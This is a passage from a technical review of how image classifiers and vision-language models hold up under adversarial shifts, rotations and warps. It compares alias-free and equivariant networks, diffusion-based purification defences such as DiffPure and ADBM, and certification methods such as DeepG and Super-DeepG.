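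Alias-free networks instead blur before every reduction and around every nonlinear step, which also covers shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended this to vision transformers. These normally cut an image into fixed patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and they usually label each patch with its position. Michaeli and Soudry built the patches up gradually with blurred reductions and dropped the position labels. They also used a form of attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information across the image, that relies on sums such as

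Σ over positions p of Kᵢ(p) · Vⱼ(p)

where Kᵢ and Vⱼ are two features of the image. A shift moves both features together, so every product turns up at a new position and the sum stays the same.

They then measured true worst cases by trying 169 cyclic shifts of each ImageNet image on each of two grids. One grid used whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels, and the other used half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels.

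| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| With APS | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

The alias-free network lost less than a point of accuracy under either attack, but took seven times as long to train. The half-pixel test probably overstates APS's robustness. For a network that ignores whole-pixel shifts, that grid contains only four different images, depending on whether the shift in each direction includes an extra half pixel. Michaeli and Soudry expect APS to do worse against shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

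Real camera movements aren't cyclic, however, and invariance to cyclic shifts doesn't guarantee invariance when new content enters at the border. Shifman and Weiss made realistic shifts by cropping larger images. The table shows, for each model, the share of images whose predicted label an attacker could change by choosing among these shifts.

| Model | Accuracy | Changed by 1 pixel | Changed by 9 pixels |
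|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 1.2 | 10.6 |

The alias-free network is the steadiest of the four unmodified models, but DINOv2 is more accurate even after a one-pixel shift. If every label the shift changed had been correct, DINOv2 would still be right on about 78% of images, more than the alias-free network gets right with no attack. OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, is the least steady, so a huge training set doesn't by itself make a model invariant. OpenCLIP's figures may look worse because it took each label from the most similar known images, while the other models used a trained classifier.

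Crop selection is Shifman and Weiss's own defence, and it needs no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. Give every crop of a fixed size within the image a score, using a fixed function of its pixels.
2. Find the crop with the highest score, ignoring those at the edge of the range.
3. Classify only that crop.

If the image shifts by a few pixels, the same crop usually scores best again, so the network receives exactly the same input. Even a fixed random filter works as the scoring function, because it only has to pick the same crop each time, not find the object. The defence fails when that crop leaves the frame or a better-scoring one enters. A rotation, a fractional shift or a little noise could also change which crop is chosen, because these alter the pixel values.

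### Building in rotations

Rotation-equivariant networks extend the same idea to rotation. A group-equivariant network (G-CNN) applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the outputs and reorders them among the filter copies but doesn't change their values, so averaging over positions and copies gives the same result as before. Harmonic networks (H-Nets) build their filters from circular harmonics, which in principle makes them equivariant to rotation by any angle. Oriented response networks (ORNs) rotate their filters during the convolution.

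*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared these designs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters. The attacks were rotations of up to 10 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and stAdv, which was run once for each possible wrong label. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded on images the network had labelled correctly.

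| Dataset and network | Rotations and shifts | Rotations | Shifts | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 80.1 |
| MNIST, H-Net | 20.5 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 70.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ORN | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | not tested |

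The G-CNN cut the success of combined rotations and shifts by 45% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, but it cut the success of stAdv by only 13% and less than 1%. Much of this difference arises because the G-CNN's equivariance covers movements of the whole image, whereas stAdv can bend one corner clockwise and another anticlockwise, which no single rotation can match. Within a small patch, however, a bend looks roughly like a small rotation. This may be why the H-Net, which handles all angles, resisted stAdv best on MNIST. But the H-Net was also the worst against actual rotations, so the design had other weaknesses.

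The G-CNN's design doesn't guarantee even the gain against rotations, because its built-in angles are multiples of 90 degrees and the test rotated images by at most 10. The gain must come from what the network learned, perhaps because sharing each filter across orientations leads it to learn features that tolerate a slight tilt. The two kinds of attack also differed in strength, since Dumont and colleagues averaged over all the rotations and shifts instead of taking the worst for each image, while stAdv optimised every warp.

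The CIFAR-10 result, which has the largest gain in points, is doubtful. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 61% accuracy under one random warp from a wider range, so it is surprising that attacks using milder warps succeeded 88% of the time on average. Dumont and colleagues also found that fewer than 20% of the attacks succeeded on any picture of a bird. They concluded that the ordinary network had learned nearly invariant features for birds alone. A simpler explanation is that it labelled almost every warped image "bird". It would then be wrong on about nine images in ten, which fits the 88%. A fault in how the test prepared the warped images could cause this, and the G-CNN's advantage might then have little to do with movement. The MNIST and ImageNet gains are more believable but smaller, at 3 points and 1 point.

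### Does shift invariance weaken a network against noise?

Training a network on wider rotations can make it easier to fool with pixel noise. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that built-in shift invariance can have the same effect. They start with a simple example in which one class contains a single image, a white dot on a grey background, and the other contains a black dot in the same place. Grey is 0, white is 1, black is −1, and d is the number of pixels.

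A linear classifier can look only at the pixel with the dot. The attacker must then change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. Now require the classifier to give the same label wherever the dot is, with cyclic shifts. For any weights w and image x, the average score over all d shifts is

(1/d) · (Σ wᵢ) · (Σ xᵢ)

The average of all shifted copies of an image depends only on the image's total brightness. If every shifted copy of the white dot lies on one side of a linear boundary, so does their average, which means the classes must differ in total brightness. The most robust shift-invariant linear classifier weights all pixels equally, and an attacker then needs a change with an ℓ2 size of only 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. In a 28 by 28 image, subtracting 1/784 from every pixel cancels the white dot's brightness. That change has an ℓ2 size of 1/28, or about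 0.04, compared with 1 for the classifier without invariance.

Singla and colleagues prove that two-layer networks of infinite width behave like linear models on this task. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, compares the image with the dot, while a convolutional network with global average pooling compares only total brightness. Their experiments with finite networks gave closely matching results.

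Invariance explains only part of the fall in robustness in this example. A classifier could add the brightest and darkest pixel values and output "white" if the sum is positive. This classifier is fully shift-invariant, yet an attacker needs a change of about 0.71 to fool it, whatever the size of the image. No shift-invariant classifier can do better for both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart. Invariance therefore accounts for the fall from 1 to 0.71, and the rest comes from the simple rule that the convolutional network learns.

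Experiments on real images agree with the theory but are hard to interpret. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones on clean images and withstood noise better. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks. It also lost accuracy more slowly as the noise grew, but it differs from those networks in many other ways. The best-controlled test used one network design on MNIST and varied only the padding around the image. The share of labels that stayed the same after a shift ranged from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant versions were less robust to noise.

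The effect also depends on the data. When Singla and colleagues built classes from random patterns, it took a smaller change to fool the convolutional network than the fully connected one (0.03 compared with 0.11). When they built classes from regular waves, it took a larger change (0.27 compared with 0.13). A shifted wave is a mixture of two waves already in its class, so requiring invariance to shifts gives the classifier little more to separate.

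The evidence on rotation is no clearer. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports that a fully equivariant ten-layer network, without adversarial training, kept 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a pixel attack with a noise limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Under the same attack on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, adding rotation branches to an ordinary network raised average accuracy from 7% to 14%, but adding both rotation and scaling branches lowered it to 3%. Dumont and colleagues found almost no protection against two pixel attacks, but one of these attacks keeps enlarging its change until the label flips, so its success rate is weak evidence. Kamath and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a conflict, finding that equivariant networks also lose noise resistance when trained on wider rotations.

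### Transformers and vision-language models

Worst-case results for transformers exist mainly for shifts. Michaeli and Soudry also ran two tests with more realistic shifts. In the first, where shifts brought in new content at the border, a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy. In the second, where shifts moved the image by fractions of a pixel, the standard transformer did better than three hybrid designs that borrow features from convolutional networks. The alias-free network did best in both tests. For rotations, the best evidence is still the 2023 GeoRobust tests of Swin and BEiT networks, which combined rotations with shifts and scaling.

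Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have had weaker tests. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tried eight cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and rotations of 30 degrees in each direction, enlarging the frame so that rotation cut nothing off. The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed and the percentage of questions whose answer changed at least once.

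| Model | Shifts, average | Shifts, at least once | Rotations, average | Rotations, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |

The "at least once" columns are worst cases over a very small set. For three of the four models, the number of answers that changed under at least one rotation was about twice the average for a single rotation. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotations therefore changed the answers to almost entirely different questions, and a finer search would probably find many more failures.

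A changed answer isn't always an error, because the original may have been wrong, or rotation may have changed the correct answer, as it can when the question is whether a squirrel is climbing up. GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers under each of shifts, rotations, cropping and scaling, so some of its changes may be variation between runs rather than an effect of movement. These models are also several generations old. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that simple geometric changes also altered answers from a newer but small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, though it too used preset changes rather than ones chosen by an attacker.

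*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches for damaging warps with an attack that imitates creased cloth or paper. The attack adds up ripples of three sizes around randomly placed centres to make a height map, moves each pixel according to the local slope, and brightens or darkens the image to match. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, adjusts settings such as the strength and frequency of the ripples. It ranks any warp that changes the label above every warp that doesn't, and ranks successful warps higher the less visible they are.

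Hu and colleagues optimised the wrinkles on 300 photographs against versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They then gave the same images to models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, whose captions and answers got worse. Optimising the wrinkles directly against those models could do more damage. The attack has no fixed limit on displacement and changes brightness as well as position, so its results don't measure robust accuracy against warps.

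No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure a vision-language model's worst-case performance over a full range of rotations, or under a flow field with a fixed budget. Anyone willing to pay for 775 queries per image could test rotations on a commercial model with Engstrom and colleagues' grid, which requires only the model's answers.

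## Cleaning the image before it is classified

A purification defence alters the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The simplest version is a blur, such as the 3 × 3 averaging filter that Xiao and colleagues tried against stAdv. It restored accuracy to about 50% on warped CIFAR-10 images and to between 59% and 80% on MNIST. Against two attacks that change pixel values, the same filter restored accuracy to about 70% and 80%.

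The blur doesn't undo the warp, because blurring a shifted image gives the same result as shifting a blurred one, apart from the borders, and this is nearly true of smooth warps too. The original label probably returns because stAdv stops pushing the image towards the target class once that class has the highest logit. This leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any further change can restore the original label.

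Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily get past the blur by including it in the attack. The filter is a fixed weighted sum, so gradients pass through it as they would through another layer at the front of the network.

### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, the defence that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model instead of a blur. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure starts the model partway through this process:

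1. Choose a diffusion time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Mix the possibly attacked image x′ with Gaussian noise r, giving √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · r. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Go back from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step, the model estimates which direction makes the noisy image more probable, and the program moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
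4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.125, which takes 125 denoising steps, when they compared defences under stAdv. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.85. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 55 on the 0–255 scale, roughly seven times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8.

Two theorems describe the trade-off in choosing t*. The first shows that adding noise steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean images. It applies to warps as well as pixel noise, but it compares distributions and doesn't track any single image's label. If every warped image were perfectly natural, the divergence would be zero before any noise was added, and the purifier would have nothing to repair.

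The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + C · √(1/α − 1) + S · ½ ln(1/α)

S depends on the size of the model's estimates, and C is at least √(2d) for an image of d numbers. More noise makes the last two terms larger, so t* has to stay small. The first term is the Euclidean size of the attacker's change, which does not depend on t*. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the second term alone is at least 33 for a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.125, while pixel noise at the usual limit has a size of at most 3.5. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee recovery from either pixel noise or a warp.

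### Why a warp might survive

Adversarial pixel noise forms a speckle that natural images don't contain. After heavy Gaussian noise covers the speckle, the denoiser tends to remove both, because it fills in each area with something more typical of photographs. This reasoning doesn't apply to a smoothly bent object, which can look natural.

Moving an edge by half a pixel might change the pixels along it by 40 levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 55 hides that change in any one pixel. But a denoiser combines information from neighbouring pixels, and averaging 16 of them along the edge reduces the standard deviation to about 14. The edge's new position is then fairly clear, and it looks as natural as the old one, so the denoiser will probably redraw the edge where the attacker put it.

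Rotations and larger shifts should survive even more easily. DiffPure keeps t* small to preserve the picture's overall layout, which the classifier needs. A rotation changes that layout, so a photograph tilted by 20 degrees should come out of the purifier still tilted by about 20 degrees. This is a prediction, since the experiments described here don't include rotations or shifts.

Purification could still help against flow fields even if it doesn't move the content back. The capped stAdv penalises roughness but doesn't forbid it, so some of its warps leave ragged outlines that a denoiser would smooth. The attacker also has to find a warp that works for most random draws of the noise, which is harder than fooling a fixed network. If a warp depends on fine details of the edges, redrawing those edges may restore the correct label.

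An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that stAdv is harder to remove than pixel noise. They varied t* on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy peaked at t* = 0.075 under ℓ∞ noise, 0.1 under ℓ2 noise and 0.15 under stAdv. Relative to the image, the best setting for stAdv adds about twice as much noise as the best one for ℓ∞ noise. This is consistent with the defence having to redraw more of the picture to remove stAdv, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether any displaced pixels returned to their places.

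### Results under stAdv

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against stAdv on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.05, using the code and default settings from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Because DiffPure adds random noise, they averaged the attack's gradients over 20 draws. They chose this number by increasing the draws until accuracy stopped falling.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with their own method, adversarial guided diffusion, in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The table compares both methods with training-based defences. Adversarial CRAIG is a faster variant of perceptual training. The ℓ2 budget is 1.

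| Defence | Unaltered | ℓ2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on stAdv | 86.2 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual training, own layers | 82.4 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Perceptual training, AlexNet | 71.6 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
| Adversarial CRAIG | 83.2 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial guided diffusion | 89.3 | 79.6 | 59.4 |

DiffPure's 36-point gain over earlier defences against unseen attacks was measured under ℓ2 noise. Under stAdv, it beat the best earlier defence in Nie and colleagues' comparison by 5.4 points. That comparison left out the AlexNet version of perceptual training, which scored higher than either purifier under stAdv but was much less accurate on clean images.

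With 512 images, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 4 points. DiffPure's lead of 1.1 points over training on stAdv is therefore too small to mean much, and even the 4.4 points between the two purifiers could partly be chance. If the attack was strong enough, it would be impressive that DiffPure matched a model trained on stAdv without using any warps in training, while keeping high accuracy under pixel noise.

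### Steering the denoiser

Adversarial guided diffusion keeps the ready-made diffusion model and adds a second network, the guide, which steers it. Lin and colleagues train the guide f to label clean images correctly and to give an image and its attacked copy similar outputs:

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + 6 · max D( f(x), f(x′) )

L is the classification loss, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and the maximum is taken over the allowed changes to the image. This resembles the penalties that keep a network's outputs stable. Only the guide needs adversarial training, which avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to attack the whole diffusion process during training.

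During purification, the guide adjusts each denoising step in two ways. It pushes the image towards a class label, presumably the guide's prediction, since the true label is unknown. It also brings its outputs for the image closer to its outputs for the attacked input, so that the denoiser doesn't turn a cat into another animal.

The second adjustment could cause serious harm if the warp also fools the guide, because the guide would then steer the denoiser towards keeping the error. For example, an earlier method guided DiffPure with the attacked image but without a robust guide. Lin and colleagues report that its accuracy under a strong ℓ∞ attack was 24%, compared with 47% for DiffPure without guidance. Their own robust guide raised accuracy to 64%. They describe training it on small additive changes, not on warps, so its usefulness against stAdv depends on whether stability under additive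 changes carries over to warps.

### Early attacks used poor gradients

A gradient attack on DiffPure must work backwards through more than a hundred runs of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same memory for any number of steps. They checked it on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, where the error shrank as the steps got smaller. This is weak evidence that the method gives accurate gradients for images passed through a deep network.

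Later researchers found much stronger attacks. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, store the intermediate images, then recompute one denoising step at a time to obtain that step's gradient. They also push the images produced during denoising away from the matching images produced during noising, which gives the attacker a useful signal at many steps instead of only at the classifier's output.

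In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues used a simpler attack with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step. They also list results from Lee and Kim (2023) and from Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
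| Nie and colleagues | Approximate, by the adjoint method | 71.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact, but too few steps or noise draws | 53.5 |
| Lee and Kim | Approximate, through a substitute process | 51.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact, with many steps and draws | 45.8 |
| Kang and colleagues (2023) | Exact, with the additional goal | 45.3 |

Doubling the steps or the draws in Li and colleagues' attack changed the result by less than half a percentage point, so the attack was probably close to its full strength. Two quite different attacks also reduced accuracy to about the same level. These results don't prove that 45% is the worst-case accuracy, but they make it a far more credible estimate than 71%.

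AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even with exact gradients. On a faster version of DiffPure, Li and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under their own attack, both with 20 noise draws. They suggest that the defence's randomness disrupts AutoAttack's rule for adjusting its step size.

Nie and colleagues checked DiffPure for gradient masking and found no sign of it. DiffPure scored 85% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 71% under the full AutoAttack suite, so the gradient attacks appeared to be working properly. DiffAttack later reduced its score to 47%. A gradient-free attack can do worse than a gradient attack even when both are weak. For the same reason, a failed attack by a query-only method such as STBA would be weak evidence that a purifier resists warps.

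Much of DiffPure's apparent strength came from randomness. Nie and colleagues compared the standard denoiser, which adds fresh noise at each step, with a version that adds noise only at the start. Under their ℓ∞ attack, accuracy was 71% with the fresh noise and 40% without it. In a similar comparison under Li and colleagues' attack, the figures were 46% and 41%, so most of the 31-point advantage seems to have come from the randomness hindering Nie and colleagues' attack.

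### What this means for the stAdv scores

These re-evaluations used pixel attacks. Kang and colleagues (2023) reported results under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, and Li and colleagues added ℓ1 noise. Lin and colleagues also tested their method with a stronger attack based on Lee and Kim's procedure, but only under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. The 55.0% and 59.4% figures under stAdv still come from the original kind of test.

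DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's CIFAR-10 scores by 10 to 26 points at the standard noise budgets. If a stronger version of stAdv lowered DiffPure's 55.0% against stAdv by the same amount, DiffPure would score between 29% and 45%, well below the network trained on stAdv. This estimate is rough, because optimising a flow field is a different problem from optimising pixel noise. But the weakness of the earlier attacks was in the gradient through the purifier, and stAdv uses that gradient too. The published scores are therefore best treated as upper bounds, and they could be far too high.

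Adversarial guided diffusion may lose less accuracy than DiffPure. In the re-test under ℓ∞ noise, it scored 64% and DiffPure scored 47%. Adversarial guided diffusion scored 78% under AutoAttack, but that test used a different diffusion time. Li and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy further than Lee and Kim's procedure did, so the 64% could also fall further.

A proper stAdv test is now practical. Li and colleagues' attack on the original DiffPure runs the diffusion network 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 times per image. They also found that a faster denoiser, DDIM, works with far fewer steps. With 5 instead of 100, clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 42%. The same attack then needs only 20,000 runs. DDIM also makes the defence itself practical, reducing the time to classify a CIFAR-10 image from 4.4 seconds at 100 steps to 0.25 seconds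 at 5.

Such a test should also vary the amount of noise. When Li and colleagues raised the diffusion time from 0.1 to 0.15 with the faster denoiser, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose from 42% to 49% and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Nie and colleagues had found that the best time for ℓ∞ noise was only 0.075, so a defender who tests with a weak attack can set up the purifier badly as well as overestimate its safety.

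### Teaching the purifier to remove an attack

Li and colleagues' own defence, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), retrains the diffusion model for purification. An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover the image that noise was added to, so if that image contains an attack, the model may recover the attack too. ADBM instead learns to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original.

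Its training images contain a share of the attack that shrinks as denoising proceeds. Write e for the attacker's change, α_t for the value of α at time t, and T for the time at which denoising starts. The training image at time t is

√α_t · (x + s_t · e) + √(1 − α_t) · r

s_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / ( α_t (1 − α_T) )

During denoising, s_t falls from 1 at the start, when t equals T and the whole attack is present, to 0 at the end. With T = 0.1, only about a quarter of the attack remains halfway through. The network learns to predict the Gaussian noise plus a matching share of e, so that removing its prediction leaves the clean image.

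Li and colleagues find the adversarial perturbation e, whose ℓ∞ norm is limited to 8/255, by taking three gradient steps that cause the denoised image to be misclassified. They keep the classifier fixed and start from an existing diffusion model, so training takes about a tenth as many steps as that model's original training.

The tests of ADBM and DiffPure used 512 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over three runs of the attacks. Both methods used the faster denoiser with five steps. The noise budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2. The first row of the table shows a network trained on ℓ∞ noise using millions of generated images.

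| Defence | Unaltered | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ℓ∞ noise | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

Both purifiers did far worse than the noise-trained network against the attack it was trained to resist, but far better against the other two. So even under the stronger attacks, purification protects against a wider range of pixel noise than adversarial training does. ADBM scores an average of 4.4 points higher than DiffPure.

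These tests don't cover warps, and neither do Li and colleagues' additional tests on ImageNet-100, which used colour changes, patch-like noise and images altered by diffusion models. The theory behind ADBM doesn't show that it would withstand warps either. According to one theorem, the purified image will be close to the original if the training loss is small, but a small loss on ℓ∞ noise doesn't imply a small loss on warped images.

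In principle, ADBM could train on warps, because the difference between a warped image and its original can serve as e. This would train the model directly to move content back. But one bent outline could come from many different originals, and a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict their average, which would blur the edge instead of restoring it. A defender could also place a purifier in front of a classifier trained on warps. Nie and colleagues found that combining DiffPure with a noise-trained classifier worked better than using DiffPure alone, but they tested the combination only under pixel noise.

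Purification also protects better when the attacker has less access to the system. In Li and colleagues' tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 42% when the attacker had full access, but 90% or higher against three pixel attacks that could only query the system and against images made to fool the classifier alone. A service that keeps its purifier private may therefore have much more protection than in the worst case, at least against pixel noise.

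### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Chen and colleagues' own defence does without a separate classifier. It uses a diffusion model that takes a class label as an additional input, and compares how well the model removes noise from the image under each label. Let E(x, y) be the average denoising error for image x when the model receives label y, suitably weighted over noise levels. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives approximately

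p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ over k of exp(−E(x, k))

With two classes, an error of 10 under "cat" and 12 under "dog" gives "cat" a probability of about 88%. Before comparing the errors, the method adjusts the image to make it more probable under the model.

The natural appearance of a smooth warp may matter less for a diffusion classifier than for purification. A purifier has to produce an image that an ordinary, fragile classifier will label correctly, so if it leaves a cat warped, the error can remain. A diffusion classifier only needs the denoising error to be lower for "cat" than for any other label. This suggests some resistance to mild warps but doesn't guarantee it, since an attacker can search for a flow field that gives another label the lowest error.

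The main obstacle is the computation the classifier requires, which Li and colleagues put at several hundred times that of ADBM. The classifier may need 1,000 denoising steps or more for each image, while ADBM needs five or fewer. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason. Testing the classifier also takes a lot of computation, since a strong stAdv attack would have to repeat the whole calculation at every attack step and for every noise draw.

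## Proving that no warp in a given range succeeds

A certificate is a proof that a network labels one image correctly under every warp in a stated range, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a proof method can fail on an image that the network labels correctly under every warp in the range. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

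### Why testing a grid isn't a proof

A grid search can't provide a certificate, because a damaging warp may lie between two tested ones, however fine the grid. Checking every warp works when the warps can produce only a finite number of different images. For example, there are 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and an evaluator can test them all, as *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out. Rotations also produce a finite number of images if each new pixel copies the nearest original pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reports that a 2017 method based on this idea took 714 seconds per ImageNet image for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Bilinear interpolation instead mixes four original pixels, so the brightness of each new pixel varies continuously with the angle and there is no finite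 list to check.

A proof then needs a limit on how much can change between the tested warps. GeoRobust can only estimate this limit for the network's output. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead calculates a limit on how fast each pixel's brightness can change. That limit is much easier to calculate because it depends only on the image and the warp.

### How DeepG works

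For a range of rotations, DeepG does the following:

1. Rotate the image by a number of sampled angles and record the brightness of each pixel.
2. For each pixel, fit one straight line below all the sampled values and another above them, as close to the samples as possible on average.
3. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel and each line can change with the angle.
4. Use this limit to move the lines apart until they must enclose the pixel's brightness at every angle in the range.
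5. Pass these bounds through the network and check that the correct class always gets the highest score.

Suppose the range is 0 to 1 degree, and a pixel has brightness 0.40 at 0 degrees, 0.43 at 0.5 degrees and 0.50 at 1 degree, on a scale from 0 to 1. With θ as the angle in degrees, the line 0.40 + 0.06θ is at or below all three samples, and the line 0.40 + 0.10θ is at or above them. But the pixel's brightness could fall below the lower line between two samples.

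To rule this out, cut the range into 250 equal parts and calculate the gap between the pixel and the lower line at the centre of each part. Each part is 0.004 degrees wide, so no angle is more than 0.002 degrees from a centre. If the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it can be at most 0.0002 smaller anywhere else than at the nearest centre. For a limit L, a range of width w and N parts, the margin is

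L × w / (2N) = 0.1 × 1 / (2 × 250) = 0.0002

If the pixel's value is 0.001 below the line at the worst of the 250 centres, lowering the line by 0.0012 makes it a true lower bound for the whole range. The upper line needs the same kind of correction.

The bounds then pass through the network layer by layer. Adding and multiplying by fixed weights keeps them straight, but most of these networks also use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the input x to a ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the verifier can bound the output from below by 0 and from above by 0.5x + 0.25. At x = 0 the true output is 0 but the upper bound is 0.25, so this step has loosened the bounds. The looseness can build up over many layers until the verifier can no longer rule out a wrong label, even if no rotation would cause one.

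Straight lines can show how pixels change together, which fixed ranges of brightness cannot. Suppose that as the image turns, one pixel brightens steadily from 0.4 to 0.5 while another darkens from 0.5 to 0.4. Their sum is always 0.9. A verifier given only the two ranges has to allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.0, but one given both brightnesses as functions of the same angle can calculate the sum exactly.

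Verifiers also divide the range into smaller intervals and check each one separately, because a pixel's brightness changes more nearly in a straight line over a narrow interval. The image is certified only if every interval passes.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it runs an optimisation program for every pixel, then repeatedly subdivides the range to find the margin. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced both procedures with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, works out the best line through each sampled value and keeps the best of these. This works because the best line must touch at least one sampled value; otherwise, moving it closer would improve it. To find the margin, Super-DeepG divides the range into a fixed number of equal parts, as in the example above.

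Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 MNIST images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG certified the same number but took 211 seconds per image. The network had labelled exactly 98 of the images correctly before rotation, so its robust accuracy on the 100 images is 98%, and no rotation within this range can lower it.

DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. The network's clean accuracy was 74%, so its true robust accuracy on those images is between 65% and 74%. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 seconds with fewer sampled angles. Some of this speedup comes from hardware rather than the new calculations, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

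Super-DeepG also certified 18 of 100 images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The network labelled 59 of the unaltered images correctly, so it is still unknown whether the other 41 correctly labelled images are robust. An attack on those 41 could show how many are real failures and how many the method was too imprecise to certify.

### Tighter bounds or narrower intervals

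Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) improve the bounds in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. Their method, PWL, fits two lines below each pixel's brightness and two above it. At each angle, the lower bound is the higher of the two lines below, and the upper bound is the lower of the two lines above. Each bound can therefore bend once to follow the brightness more closely. PWL then checks the network with a slower but more exact solver.

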